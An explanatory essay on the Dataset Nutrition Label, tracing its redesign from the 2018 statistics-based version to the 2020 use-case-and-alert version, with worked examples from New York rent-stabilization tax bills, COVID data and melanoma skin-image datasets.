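# The second-generation Dataset Nutrition Label: from statistics to use cases and context

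## The first label of 2018 and why its makers changed it

The Dataset Nutrition Label is a short, standard summary of a dataset for people who are deciding whether to build a statistical or artificial intelligence (AI) model with it. Its name and idea come from the Nutrition Facts panel on American food packages. The Data Nutrition Project, a US non-profit, published the first version in 2018 and a heavily redesigned one in late 2020. The first Label mostly gave readers statistics, whereas the second-generation Label lets them pick a purpose for the data and see the known problems for that purpose. Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2022) describe the redesign in *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)*, a short paper written for a 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and posted online in January 2022.

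Both versions of the Label were made because models copy the faults in the data they learn from. For example, three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on as many as 33% of darker-skinned women. Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018), who introduced the first Label in *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, attribute this kind of failure to unrepresentative training data. They add that developers tend to discover such faults only once the model is built or even in use, when the effort spent on it can't be recovered and it may already have harmed someone.

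Many developers used data they had found rather than collected themselves. In Consumer Reports' *The Data Nutrition Project*, project co-founder Kasia Chmielinski describes a search for lists of American surnames that led to machine-learning sites, government sites and benchmark datasets, with no good way to judge whether to use any of them. The documentation of such "found data" may be absent or incomplete, or it may follow the conventions of a field that the new user does not know. Documentation is still inadequate. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) reports that, for 100 popular datasets on four public repositories, information on how to use the data was the most common kind, while explanations of how the data were generated or maintained were very poor.

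### What the makers borrowed from food

The project began in 2018 in Assembly, a fellowship that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab ran together. The fellows had four months to develop a project on the ethics and governance of AI. Chmielinski recalled in a 2024 interview, The Product Experience's *AI ethics advice from former White House technologist*, that the press was then full of stories about harmful AI systems, but hardly anyone was asking about the data behind them. Somebody in the group saw the nutrition label on a box of cookies, which raised the question of why data had nothing like it. Berkman Klein Center's *The “Dataset Nutrition Label Project” Tackles Dataset Health and Standards* (2019) sums up the premise with the old saying "garbage in, garbage out".

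Congress made the food panel compulsory for many packaged foods in 1990. It has a standard format, buyers see it when deciding what to buy, and it relates each quantity to an outside benchmark, the Daily Value. Holland and colleagues copied all of this, down to the black type on white. The surveys they cite gave them some reason to think it would work. More than 80% of consumers said they looked at the panel when choosing food, and about a third had stopped buying a food because of what they read there. Consumers also said the Daily Value confused them.

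Unlike the food panel, the Label is not required by law. In 2023, on Art Is Not Thing's *Truth Makers (Part I)*, Chmielinski described seeing an unlabelled cake in a bakery window and wondering what was in it, a habit formed by years of labels on everything else, but added that companies will not tell anyone what is in their data unless they have to. A second difference matters more for what happened to the design: people use datasets for many different purposes, whereas everybody who buys food means to eat it, so one benchmark can serve nearly all buyers.

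Holland and colleagues also ran an anonymous online survey about how people examine data. Of those who answered, 47% said they did some analysis before building a model, and 74% said their organisation had no explicit best practices for it. For their methods, 59% relied mainly on experience and self-teaching from tutorials, blogs and similar sources. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that the survey had a small reach, and it leaned towards Americans and Europeans in the private sector. They recommended a more rigorous survey. They also concluded that there was "widespread interest" in better practice, although the percentages they report describe current practice rather than interest in improving it.

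### Seven modules and one dataset

The first Label consisted of self-contained modules, which the person making a Label could include or leave out to suit the dataset. Only the metadata module was required. Holland and colleagues considered only tables of fewer than 10,000 rows and built their prototype on Dollars for Docs, a database from the non-profit newsroom ProPublica. It lists payments from drug and medical-device companies to doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015. ProPublica compiled it from records released by a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services. The figures in the prototype come from a 500-row subset.

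| Module | Contents | What a reader saw for Dollars for Docs |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | File name, format, size, licence, share of missing cells | 500 rows, 18 columns, 5.2% of cells missing |
| Provenance | Source, author, contacts, version history | The federal agency as source, ProPublica as author |
| Variables | A description of each column | For example, that ProPublica merged two strengths of the drug Zorvolex under one name |
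| Statistics | Averages, ranges, most and least frequent entries | The drug Xarelto in 200 rows; a median payment of $14 and a mean of $134 |
| Pair plots | Distributions and linear correlations for two columns of the reader's choice | Payments by state, with California and New York standing out |
| Probabilistic model | Artificial data from an inferred statistical model | Likely payments for the drug Eliquis in different states |
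| Ground truth correlations | Correlations with an outside dataset | Payments against census demographics |

A person has to write the metadata, provenance and variable descriptions, but software can produce the statistics and pair plots. Much of the appeal was that the Label would provide the histograms and summaries that data scientists otherwise compute themselves when they first open a file. The probabilistic module used BayesDB, an MIT program that infers how a table's columns relate and generates artificial data from those relationships. A reader could use it to estimate the pattern for a drug with few records.

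Some of these statistics are useful. A reader can see in seconds that two fifths of the rows concern a single drug, and a mean almost ten times the median shows that a few large payments pull up the average. The statistics also show that 9.4% of the payment amounts are missing, but nothing on the Label explains why or whether it matters.

### The census comparison

The ground truth module was the most ambitious of the seven. A dataset with no column for race can still carry information about race if another variable acts as a proxy, or stand-in, for it. Zip codes are the usual example, since Americans of different races often live in different places. Holland and colleagues looked for such proxies using a second dataset, the 2010 US census, which they treated as accurate.

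The calculation is simple. Take the payments in each zip code, either as a total or per person. Take a census figure for the same zip code, such as the share of residents who are white. Then compute the Pearson correlation between the two:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the payment figure for zip code i, yᵢ is its census figure, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages across zip codes. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Holland and colleagues found a slight positive correlation between payments and white zip codes, and a slight negative one between payments and rural zip codes. Spending per person showed similar overall trends. (The 18 columns that the Label describes do not include a zip code. The finest location among them is the state, and the paper has no explanation of where the zip codes came from.)

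The chart shows the correlation with race but not how to handle it, which depends on what the reader is building. If an analyst wants to forecast how much drug companies will spend in each region, the correlation is part of the pattern to forecast, and removing it could make the forecast worse. If another analyst wants to use payment records to choose which doctors an insurer should audit, the same correlation is a warning that audits may fall unevenly on white and non-white areas. That analyst urgently needs to decide whether to drop a column, adjust for something or look for other data.

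The correlation describes places, so it doesn't show the race of any particular doctor or patient. It also doesn't identify a cause. If large teaching hospitals cluster in cities, that alone could produce the rural result. There is also no threshold at which a correlation becomes a problem. Holland and colleagues offered the module only as initial evidence that should prompt further analysis, which is reasonable, but readers still have to decide whether a correlation matters. They also warned that a faulty benchmark could make the comparison futile or even harmful. They proposed labeling the benchmark datasets too, but the same problem could arise with those labels.

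*Symphony* (2022), a paper from outside the project on interactive interfaces for machine learning, criticized the first Label on practical grounds. It said the Label offered simple aggregate charts without any samples of the data and did not work on the platforms practitioners use for their work.

### Datasheets for Datasets

Shortly before the first Label appeared, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed a dataset document with very little arithmetic in it. *Datasheets for Datasets* takes its analogy from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The proposed datasheet is a long set of questions for a dataset's creators about its motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. They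 include who funded the dataset, whether the people in it consented, and whether there are tasks for which nobody should use it.

Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in datasheets, because the questions are partly meant to make dataset creators reflect on their choices, preferably before they collect any data. The first Label's makers hoped to automate much of their process. Gebru and colleagues admit that datasheets take time to write, and they mention the Label as an example of a format that records less information in order to fit into existing routines.

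*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends that no registry admit a training dataset without a datasheet. Datasheets also shaped the redesigned Label, whose makers took many of the questions for its descriptive section directly from Gebru and colleagues. The Data Nutrition Project's web guide, *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, lists several sources for that section and calls datasheets the most central.

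### What practitioners told the makers

After the 2018 launch, the team sought feedback from dataset owners, data scientists, analysts, product managers and others. Chmielinski and colleagues report three main points. First, a single static label cannot be relevant to everyone who uses a dataset, because there are too many possible uses. Second, many data scientists want to deal with problems in their data but lack the time, the expertise or a tool to find the relevant ones. Third, people who evaluate a dataset often have a use in mind already, so they look for problems that affect that use rather than browse.

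Chmielinski and colleagues credit the redesign to "interviews and feedback", but they do not say how many interviews they held, how they chose people, what they asked or whether the answers disagreed. Gebru and colleagues describe their own revisions in much more detail. Over roughly a year they wrote trial datasheets for two well-known datasets, tested the questions on product teams at two large US technology companies, collected comments from dozens of people and consulted outside lawyers, and they explain what they changed as a result. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises another study of data documentation, which is based on interviews with 14 practitioners at one company. That sample is small, but readers at least know its size. The feedback on the Label is best read as the designers' account of their reasons, and each reason needs other support.

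The example of the two analysts with their shared chart is enough to show that one label cannot serve every use, so interviews are hardly needed to support the point. The first Label let readers choose which columns to compare, but this helps only those who know what to look for. A label organized around a list of uses has a similar problem, because if the uses are innumerable, no list can cover them all. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge this limit in datasheets, since creators cannot foresee every use or misuse, and Chmielinski and colleagues accept that harm may come from uses that a label omits. The case for a label that varies with the use is therefore good, but the case that a handful of uses is enough is weaker.

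There is better outside evidence for the shortage of time and expertise. It also fits the 2018 survey, though that may not count for much. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners in 28 organisations, which found that documentation was one of the biggest challenges of putting machine learning into production. According to the study, the documentation of public datasets is "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data". The good intentions are harder to confirm, because people who agree to talk to a non-profit about data quality are probably keener on it than most. A lack of time is a reason for someone else to examine the data, but it does not settle how to present the findings. A program that computes statistics also saves time, which is what the first Label's makers had promised.

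Chmielinski supplied the missing step in the 2024 interview, which is that data scientists can quickly run the statistics themselves, but they can't learn from the file how somebody filled in missing values or cleaned the data, or who paid for it. This seems to me a stronger argument for the change than anything in the 2020 paper, though it came four years later. It also agrees with the finding that public repositories are worst at documenting how data came about.

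The point most relevant to the new design is that people look for data with a use in mind. This claim rests largely on the makers' word, but it has some support. When Gebru and colleagues tested and revised their questions, they added the section on uses, which was one of the two biggest changes. Chmielinski's surname search also began with a purpose. This evidence does not show that people choose better data when a label follows their purpose. A reader who looks only for problems with one use may miss a serious fault elsewhere.

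In the Consumer Reports essay, Chmielinski compares the redesign to allergen warnings. An ingredient list is the same for every buyer, but a gluten warning matters a great deal to some buyers and not at all to others. So the team set aside the quantitative modules and turned to written facts and flagged problems, which appear after a reader chooses a use. They expected to bring quantitative measures back in later versions.

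## How the 2020 label works

The second-generation Label is an interactive web page with three panes, called Overview, Use Cases & Alerts, and Dataset Info. Chmielinski and colleagues previewed it at NeurIPS's *Workshop on Dataset Curation and Security* on 11 December 2020. Much of the detail about it comes from the Data Nutrition Project's web guide. The guide mostly uses "modeling objective" for what Chmielinski and colleagues call a "prediction", the statistical task a model will perform.

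The team designed the page for data scientists who are looking for a dataset and already have a purpose in mind, according to the Data Nutrition Project's *The Tool*. The project's home page says the design won the Digital Humanity Award of the Prix Ars Electronica, an international arts and science prize, in 2022. The award recognizes the design, but it isn't evidence that people choose better data with the label.

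### The Overview pane

The Overview opens by default and shows every reader the same thing, which makes it the closest of the three panes to the panel on a food package. It briefly describes the dataset and gives its creator, the period it covers and its file format. It also lists use cases, worded as questions, and gives the number of alerts, which are problems or restrictions that the label's maker has flagged. For example, the Data Nutrition Project's *TaxBills NYC Dataset (joined.csv)*, a label for data on rent-stabilized apartments in New York, has four alerts and six use cases, including "Where is gentrification happening?"

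The rest of the pane consists of charts of the alerts and nine badges. A badge is an icon that gives a short answer to a standard question:

| Badge | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Quality review | Yes, no |
| Individual-level data | Yes, no |
| Ethical review | Yes, no |
| Information about people | Yes, no |
| Information about subpopulations | Yes, no |
| Licence | Commercial, non-commercial |
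| Funding source | One non-profit, one for-profit company, government, several sources |
| Update frequency | Daily, weekly, annually, static |
| Data source | One, several |

The significance of a badge depends on the dataset, so the badges are not grades. A "no" for ethical review would be alarming for a collection of medical photographs but unremarkable for a table of rainfall. A "yes" for quality review doesn't show who did the review or what they checked, so readers have to look for that in the Dataset Info pane. Reading a badge alone is also risky. The New York label has the badge for data that is not about people, presumably because each row describes a building, but one of its four alerts concerns racial bias. A model trained on the data could affect the people who live in those buildings.

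Alert counts are also an unreliable way to compare datasets. A dataset may have no alerts because nobody examined it closely, while an owner who reports every known fault ends up with the longest list, so readers who compare totals will favour less candid owners. The label's makers hoped that readers would use alerts to compare datasets in the same field, and they planned to build a comparison view in 2021.

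### Choosing a use case and a prediction

In the second pane, the reader first picks a use case, which is the real-world question they want to answer, and then a prediction that would serve it. The page then shows the alerts that matter for that combination, along with any relevant FYIs, which are useful facts that need no remedy.

The web guide's example of a prediction, for a set of skin photographs, is "Identify diagnosis in lesion images", a task that leaves the choice of algorithm open. Chmielinski and colleagues define a prediction as the "mathematical method or strategy" for addressing the use case, which sounds like a choice between techniques such as regression and clustering. The example is a better guide to the design than the definition, because whether a fault in the data matters depends mostly on what the model is supposed to predict.

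It also explains why the reader has to choose both a use case and a prediction. Suppose that Dollars for Docs, the database of drug-company payments behind the first Label, had a second-generation Label with the use case "How do drug companies spend their marketing money?" One analyst might answer it by predicting total payments in each state, and another by predicting payments for each strength of each drug. The database merges two strengths of the drug Zorvolex under one name, which doesn't affect the state totals but makes the second analyst's figures for Zorvolex wrong. An alert about the merger should therefore appear only for the second prediction, although the use case is the same.

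An alert describes a problem and any available mitigation, which is a step that removes or reduces the problem. One alert on the New York label warns that some apartment counts are estimates. Chmielinski explains in the Consumer Reports essay that this alert also describes how to identify the estimates so that an analyst can remove them.

Some alerts concern particular groups of people, for instance when the data includes individuals' race or gender. The label's maker marks these with "Potentials for Harm" tags, which name the communities or domains the problem could affect. Practitioners are meant to pay special attention to the tags when their models affect people. The tags don't indicate how likely or serious the harm is.

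### The Dataset Info pane and where alerts come from

The third pane is conventional written documentation in five categories: description, composition, provenance, collection and management (who looks after the dataset). The team borrowed questions from datasheets and adjusted them after feedback from people at the Department of Education, the cancer centre Memorial Sloan Kettering and the location-data company SafeGraph.

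Software also turns many of the answers into FYIs. For example, if the label's creator records that the data ends in 2015, the software could generate an FYI to that effect. Alerts take more effort because someone has to use judgement to recognize the problem, decide which predictions it affects and write down any remedy. Under the web guide, the label's creator is responsible for this and also draws up the lists of use cases and predictions. For the first few labels, the project's team did the work with the dataset owners and subject experts. Chmielinski and colleagues accurately call the whole process "semi-automated".

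The manual work also grows quickly with the length of the lists, which is a strong practical reason to keep them short. A label with six use cases and two predictions for each has twelve combinations, and its maker should in principle check every known problem against all twelve.

Gebru and colleagues had already asked dataset creators whether anything about the data could harm people in later uses, and what a user could do about it. In a datasheet, the answer is a paragraph that the reader has to find, but the second-generation Label lists such answers under the uses they affect and shows them when the reader picks one of those uses.

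### What the colours mean

Each alert's colour shows whether the problem has a known mitigation, not how serious the problem is. According to the web guide, red means there is no known mitigation and yellow means there is a known and accessible one. FYIs are green because they need no mitigation.

The sources differ slightly on the rest of the scale. Chmielinski and colleagues describe a "three-point" scale for alerts. *Dataset Nutrition Label*, a Harvard case study of the project, divides alerts into those that users can mitigate, those they cannot and those they "might" be able to. The three points could be red, yellow and green, which leaves no place for "might", or they could be "can", "might" and "cannot", which makes green a fourth colour. None of these documents gives a colour for "might".

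Red marks a fault that can't be fixed and yellow marks one that can, regardless of how serious the fault is. A trivial gap that nobody can fill is red, and a fault that would wreck a model is yellow if there is a way to correct it. People used to traffic lights will probably read red as "dangerous" and yellow as "less dangerous", and will often be wrong. The scheme suits someone deciding whether to use a dataset at all, since a fault they can fix is a poor reason to reject it. But they also need to know how serious the faults are, which the colour doesn't show.

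Practitioners may also fail to apply a known remedy. The web guide's example of a yellow alert is a restriction on use, which a practitioner can mitigate by following the licence. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cite three well-known datasets of faces and people. The licence for one of these, MS-Celeb-1M, allowed only non-commercial research. Of the 21 online code repositories they found that offered models trained on it, only three carried the same restriction.

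### Is missing data really beyond repair?

The web guide's example of a red alert is missing data, which it says cannot be mitigated. As a general rule this is wrong. Austin, White and colleagues (2021), in *Missing Data in Clinical Research*, set out the three standard cases:

- **Missing completely at random.** The gap has nothing to do with the person, as when a laboratory loses a blood sample. The complete records still represent everyone, so an analyst who drops the incomplete ones loses precision but does not introduce bias.
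- **Missing at random.** Other recorded variables account for the gaps. Doctors might order a test less often for older patients, for example, while the file has everyone's age.
- **Missing not at random.** The gap depends on the missing value itself, even after allowing for everything on record. Richer people, for instance, may be less willing to report their income.

A common remedy is multiple imputation. The analyst builds a model that predicts the missing values from the recorded ones and uses it to fill each gap with a plausible value, including some random variation. They do this M times, which gives M complete copies of the dataset, then run the same analysis on every copy and average the results. The variance of the averaged result is

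T = W + (1 + 1/M) × B

Here W is the average variance within the copies, and B is the variance between their results, which accounts for the uncertainty about the missing values. If W is 4, B is 1 and there are 20 copies, T is 5.05, so the standard error is about 2.25. An analyst who filled each gap once and treated the guesses as real data would report a standard error of 2.

Multiple imputation works well when values are missing at random or completely at random. In its standard form it fails for the income example, because analysts can't learn from the reported incomes how much more the people who didn't report theirs earn. Analysts also can't test the data to determine whether values are missing at random or not at random. Austin and colleagues advise using clinical knowledge to judge which is plausible.

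The right colour for missing data depends on why it is missing, which the dataset owner may know but other people usually can't work out from the file. The second-generation Label is meant to pass on this kind of knowledge. The first Label counted the missing payment amounts without explaining them. A red alert for all missing data would hardly be an improvement, but an alert that explained the gap could let an analyst repair it. The web guide's example makes more sense if "missing data" means people or places that nobody ever recorded, since imputation can't restore a group that is absent from the file.

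### What the makers gave up

The two versions of the Label differ in who does the work as well as in what they contain:

| | First Label (2018) | Second-generation Label (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Seven modules, mostly statistics and charts | Badges, written facts, and alerts sorted by use |
| Audience | Professionals who use data in automated decision-making | Data scientists and developers with a purpose in mind; also researchers and journalists |
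| Who produces it | Anyone; the makers assigned the job to no particular group | The label's creator; at first, the project's team with dataset owners and subject experts |
| What software does | Computes the statistics and pair plots | Turns answers into FYIs and matches alerts to the reader's choices |

Dropping the first Label's statistics removed a chance to discover something unexpected, which was a greater loss than the averages and histograms themselves, since those were easy to replace. The first Label's comparison with the census could reveal an unsuspected link between payments and race, whereas an alert can only record a problem that is already known. Holland and colleagues valued the interactive modules partly because readers could explore the data "free of preconceived notions developed during Label generation". The second-generation Label consists largely of preconceived notions,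 though they come from people who know the data well.

Replacing statistics with written descriptions also had benefits. Holland and colleagues had warned that an adversary could in theory use detailed distributions to approximate the contents of a private dataset, and a written account of where data came from reveals much less. Written facts also stay accurate for longer than an average, which can change every day as rows are added. Each second-generation Label has a date, and Chmielinski and colleagues argue that much of its content remains valid while the dataset changes, as long as the use cases and columns stay the same. This is a little optimistic, because the meaning of the data can change even when the columns don't. If a health department changes its definition of a case, for example, the numbers no longer mean the same thing and the label needs a new alert.

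The design leaves room for the quantitative modules that its makers expected to bring back. An alert about a proxy for race, for example, would be more convincing next to a chart of its correlation with race.

### Uses that nobody listed

The reader gets targeted warnings only for the uses on the list. If the label for Dollars for Docs covered only forecasts of regional spending, an analyst choosing doctors for an insurer to audit would find no matching use case, and so no warning about the link with race. They might well conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

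In the web guide, the label's makers describe the lists as "indicative" of the most common known or intended uses, not exhaustive. They recommend consulting subject experts about any other use. Chmielinski and colleagues add that some harms emerge only with time, especially in new and fast-changing data, so the label may not deal with them until a later version.

There is good evidence that unlisted uses are common. *Right the docs* (2023) quotes a practitioner interviewed about dataset documentation, who said that "people are going to use it for things you didn't intend". Peng and colleagues found 41 datasets and models that other people had derived from the three datasets they studied, and judged that 21 of the 41 enabled new applications that could raise ethical concerns. In one case, researchers added masks to the photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set, to help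 software recognize people with covered faces. Critics object that this invades the privacy of people who may want to hide their faces. The three datasets were popular and already controversial, so the proportion of derivatives that raise such concerns is probably higher than for an ordinary dataset.

A label written at a dataset's release can miss later uses and flaws, as the history of Labeled Faces in the Wild suggests. Its creators published it in 2007 as a research benchmark and stressed that it was more diverse than earlier photographs taken in laboratories. Face recognition then improved enough for companies to sell it, and some of them advertised their scores on the benchmark. In 2019 a disclaimer appeared on the dataset's website saying that nobody should use the dataset to verify the performance of a commercial system, partly because it was not diverse enough. Even a conscientious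 label from 2007 would probably have omitted the commercial use and listed the diversity as a strength.

The advice to consult an expert is sound, but it is least useful to the people the redesign was for, who are short of time and expertise. The label helps them with a listed use because someone has already consulted experts about it. For an unlisted use, they lack that help but can still read the Dataset Info pane, which does not depend on the use, and look through the alerts for similar uses. That is better than nothing, but the redesign was meant to spare them this kind of browsing.

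A dataset owner could also leave out a use on purpose. Chmielinski and colleagues say it would be a failure if someone used the Label to "ethics-wash" a dataset with known problems. They consider this impossible with the 2020 version but possible with later ones. They don't explain why, but the likely reason is that their own team helped make every 2020 label. Once owners write labels alone, they can make a dataset look free of problems by omitting its most troubling use, even if everything they write is true.

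## The example labels and the work with dataset owners

According to the web guide, the Data Nutrition Project's team worked with dataset owners and subject experts to choose the use cases for the first second-generation Labels, and with the owners on the alerts. Chmielinski and colleagues planned labels with three groups: the COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort at The Atlantic magazine that collected pandemic figures from US states; JustFix, a New York non-profit that builds software for tenants; and a team at Memorial Sloan Kettering that works on skin images.

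Dataset owners can explain decisions that the data file doesn't record. In *A Patient-Centric Dataset of Images and Metadata for Identifying Melanomas*, Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues (2020) explain that they coded every lesion in their skin-image dataset as either melanoma or benign. They put moles with severely abnormal cells in the benign group and did not distinguish early from invasive melanomas. A developer with only the spreadsheet would not know that some of the "benign" moles had worried a pathologist.

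### TaxBills NYC

New York City landlords register more than 800,000 apartments as rent-stabilized, which limits how much they can raise the rent. The state publishes a list of the buildings but not the number of stabilized apartments in each. In *Whither Rent Regulation*, the data researcher John Krauss (2015) complained that a fully stabilized building looks the same on that list as a building with one stabilized apartment left.

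Krauss found the numbers in property tax bills. Landlords pay a $10 fee for each stabilized apartment, as Pezenik (2015) reported in the West Side Rag, a neighbourhood news site, so $120 in fees implies 12 apartments. With some help from other volunteer programmers, Krauss collected every bill since 2008 for every building that might have stabilized apartments. It could then be calculated, for example, that the council district around the Upper West Side lost 7,642 stabilized apartments, or 23%, between 2007 and 2014.

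The Data Nutrition Project's label for this dataset lists six use cases, which amount to the following questions:

1. How many stabilized apartments does a particular building have?
2. Has a building lost any?
3. Is there a pattern of deregulation in a building?
4. Is there such a pattern across one landlord's buildings?
5. Where might landlords be abusing tax abatements or breaking their rules?
6. Where is gentrification happening?

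Anyone can answer the first two by looking up a number. The last requires a theory of how lost apartments relate to gentrification, which the tax bills can't supply. The rest of the Overview pane contains these badges and alerts:

| Part of the label | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Badges on people | Not about people; individual-level data; no subpopulations |
| Badges on reviews | Quality review; no ethical review |
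| Badges on terms and funding | Commercial licence; several funding sources |
| Badges on source and updates | One data source; annual updates |
| Provenance alerts | 1: misrepresentation |
| Collection alerts | 2: socioeconomic bias, inaccurate prediction |
| Composition alerts | 1: racial bias |
| Completeness and description alerts | None |

The zero for completeness is surprising, because the data's best-known fault is missing apartments. Krauss called registration voluntary in practice, since a landlord who dislikes the legal rent can "forget" to register and leave the tenant to go to court. City officials told ProPublica that unregistered buildings were the main reason the official count of stabilized apartments fell so far below the city's survey estimate. The label may cover this under another heading, such as misrepresentation, but a reader who glances at the category totals could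 easily conclude that the data is complete.

### Removing the estimates

In the Consumer Reports essay, Chmielinski describes an alert about estimated apartment counts. The alert includes a remedy that an outsider might not have worked out alone, which is to find the estimates and remove them. Whether analysts should do so depends on the question they are trying to answer.

Deleting the estimates makes sense for an analyst tracking losses over time. Suppose a building has 20 stabilized apartments in each of three successive years, but the data gives an estimate of 15 for the second. The data would show a loss and a recovery, neither of which happened. Without the estimate, the analyst would correctly see no change between the first year and the third.

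Deletion does more harm if the analyst wants a total for the whole city, which is close to the use Chmielinski gives as an example. Suppose 1,000 buildings have ten stabilized apartments each, and the counts for 100 of those buildings are estimates. Deleting those 100 buildings cuts the total from 10,000 to 9,000, even if every estimate was nearly right. The analyst could scale the total up, but this works only if the deleted buildings resemble the others. A tenant who wants to know about one building would probably prefer an estimate to a blank.

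### Racial bias in data about buildings

TaxBills NYC has the badge for data that is not about people, but the number of rent-stabilized apartments in a building reveals something about who lives there. According to the NYU Furman Center's *Understanding Different Segments of New York City's Rent-Stabilized Housing Stock*, the typical stabilized household has lived in its apartment for eight years, compared with three for unregulated renters. About a quarter of stabilized households spend more than half their income on rent. Addresses can also stand in for race, as zip codes did in the first Label's census comparison.

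Gaps in registration could then turn into racial bias. *This interactive map shows how rapidly rent-controlled apartments are disappearing in NYC* (Fontana, 2016) used a map that Krauss made from the tax bills. It noted that Bushwick in Brooklyn had the second-largest apparent loss of stabilized apartments, after the Upper East Side. Fontana suspected that many of Bushwick's landlords had "forgotten" to register. If the city used the counts to decide where to offer free legal help to stabilized tenants, it would overlook the tenants of unregistered buildings, who may need lawyers the most. If such buildings were more common in black or Latino neighbourhoods, the policy would disadvantage those residents even though the data has no column for race.

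The badge may also help explain why the dataset had no ethical review. Research ethics boards mostly examine studies of human subjects, so they usually wouldn't review data about buildings. The racial bias alert partly makes up for the lack of review.

### From evictions to tax bills

Chmielinski and colleagues had announced a somewhat different housing label, on evictions and housing complaints, with JustFix as the collaborator. The published label credits Krauss as the dataset's creator and covers neither evictions nor complaints, although Chmielinski still referred to "eviction data" in the Consumer Reports essay. Evictions, complaints and the tax-bill counts are separate datasets in nycdb, a free collection of New York housing data.

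The connection is probably Who Owns What, a JustFix website that tenants use to look up their landlords. According to the housing magazine Shelterforce, the site combines eviction and complaint records with the stabilization counts from taxbills.nyc, Krauss's collection. The project's home page lists JustFix as a former collaborator on label research. The planned housing label most likely became a label for one of the datasets JustFix relied on.

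### Data that changes every day

The COVID Tracking Project updated its figures daily, so its label had to rely on a date and on content that doesn't depend on new rows, the two safeguards Chmielinski and colleagues proposed for changing data.

A label's maker can write alerts that stay true as the dataset changes. For instance, according to NYU Data Catalog's *The COVID Tracking Project*, the data on race and ethnicity came only from states and territories that collected it. An alert about this limitation would stay true however many states joined, but one naming the missing states might be wrong within a week.

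This approach can still fail when a definition changes. Suppose a state reports 1,000 laboratory tests, of which 100 are positive, and then adds 1,000 rapid tests to the same column, of which 40 are positive. The share of positive tests falls from 10% to 7%, but the epidemic may not have changed. An analyst could tell from the label's date that the warning might be old, but would need a record of changes to the data to learn that rapid tests had been added.

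Old entries can change too. THE CITY (2023), a New York news site, reported in December 2023 that the state had raised its count of rent-regulated apartments for 2021 from 927,000 to 959,000 as late registrations came in. An analyst who used the first figure would have missed 32,000 apartments. This supports the designers' argument, since a warning that recent counts are provisional would be just as useful every year.

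The COVID label was a fairly short test of this. The team planned to release it in December 2020, and the COVID Tracking Project stopped collecting data on 7 March 2021, after which the label described a finished archive.

### The skin images

The two skin-image datasets come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which released them for public competitions in 2018 and 2020. They consist of dermoscopic images, close-ups that doctors take with a magnifying instrument. According to the Harvard case study, the project worked with a consortium of hospitals on its melanoma labels.

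The 2018 data draws on HAM10000, a large collection of images of common pigmented lesions. A typical record in ISIC's archive includes the patient's approximate age, the part of the body and a specific diagnosis, such as an ordinary mole. The web guide's modeling objective for this dataset, "Identify diagnosis in lesion images", is therefore reasonable.

The 2020 dataset has 33,126 images of skin lesions from 2,056 patients, and 584 of the images show melanomas. For about 96% of the benign lesions, doctors did no biopsy and instead agreed that the lesion was harmless or watched it for at least six months. Most of the hospitals recorded no specific diagnosis for these lesions. A developer can therefore train a model to separate melanomas from other lesions, but most of the images lack the diagnosis needed to train it to name the lesion. Accuracy can be misleading even for the simpler task,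 because a model that called every image benign would be right 98.2% of the time and miss every melanoma.

The main advantage of the 2020 data is that it identifies which images come from the same patient. Dermatologists look for the "ugly duckling", a mole that stands out from the patient's others, and Rotemberg and colleagues wanted developers to build models that could do the same. Algorithms from the 2018 competition had already beaten more than 500 doctors and other readers at judging single images, but doctors in a clinic can see the rest of the patient's skin. A developer choosing between the datasets would need to know whether the images are grouped by patient, and a list of use cases can make that difference obvious.

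The 2020 data also includes 425 exact duplicates because of a clerical error. If one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model is tested on an image it was trained on, which inflates its score. ISIC (2020) provides a list of the duplicates, so developers can easily delete them.

### What the images leave out about skin tone

The shortage of dark-skinned patients has no such remedy. Rotemberg and colleagues say that large collections like theirs tend to under-represent darker skin, partly because melanoma is rarer in some populations and partly because access to care is unequal. Their images came from specialist centres, including a programme in Vienna where most patients have fair skin. They warn that models may overdiagnose or underdiagnose melanoma in people with darker skin, and advise caution in applying such models to the world's population.

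Developers can't easily check for this problem themselves, because the 2020 metadata includes age, sex and the part of the body but not skin tone. Researchers have to estimate it from the image. One common measure is the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Here L* is the lightness of the skin around the lesion, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* measures how yellow that skin is. Higher angles mean lighter skin. If b* is 15, for example, a lightness of 70 gives an angle of about 53° and a lightness of 40 gives about −34°. Lighting and camera settings can distort the angle.

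*Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes neural networks that estimate skin tone much better than earlier methods based on representative pixels. The researchers applied the networks to ISIC 2020 and estimated that fewer than 1% of the subjects had type V or VI skin, the two darkest types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale.

One percent of the 2,056 patients in the training data would be about 20 people. Roughly a fifth of the patients had a melanoma, so at that rate about four of the 20 would have one. If a model detected melanoma in three of those four, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. Developers can measure the gap with better estimates of skin tone, but they need images of other patients to fill it.

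### When the people describing the flaws have a stake

Veronica Rotemberg, the first author of the paper on the 2020 images, directs the imaging informatics programme at Memorial Sloan Kettering and is one of the Data Nutrition Project's research collaborators. Rotemberg is therefore an obvious person to consult about the dataset, but also has a professional interest in its success. It is reassuring that Rotemberg and colleagues disclosed the clerical error and published the warning about darker skin, even though they had good reason to want people to use their images.

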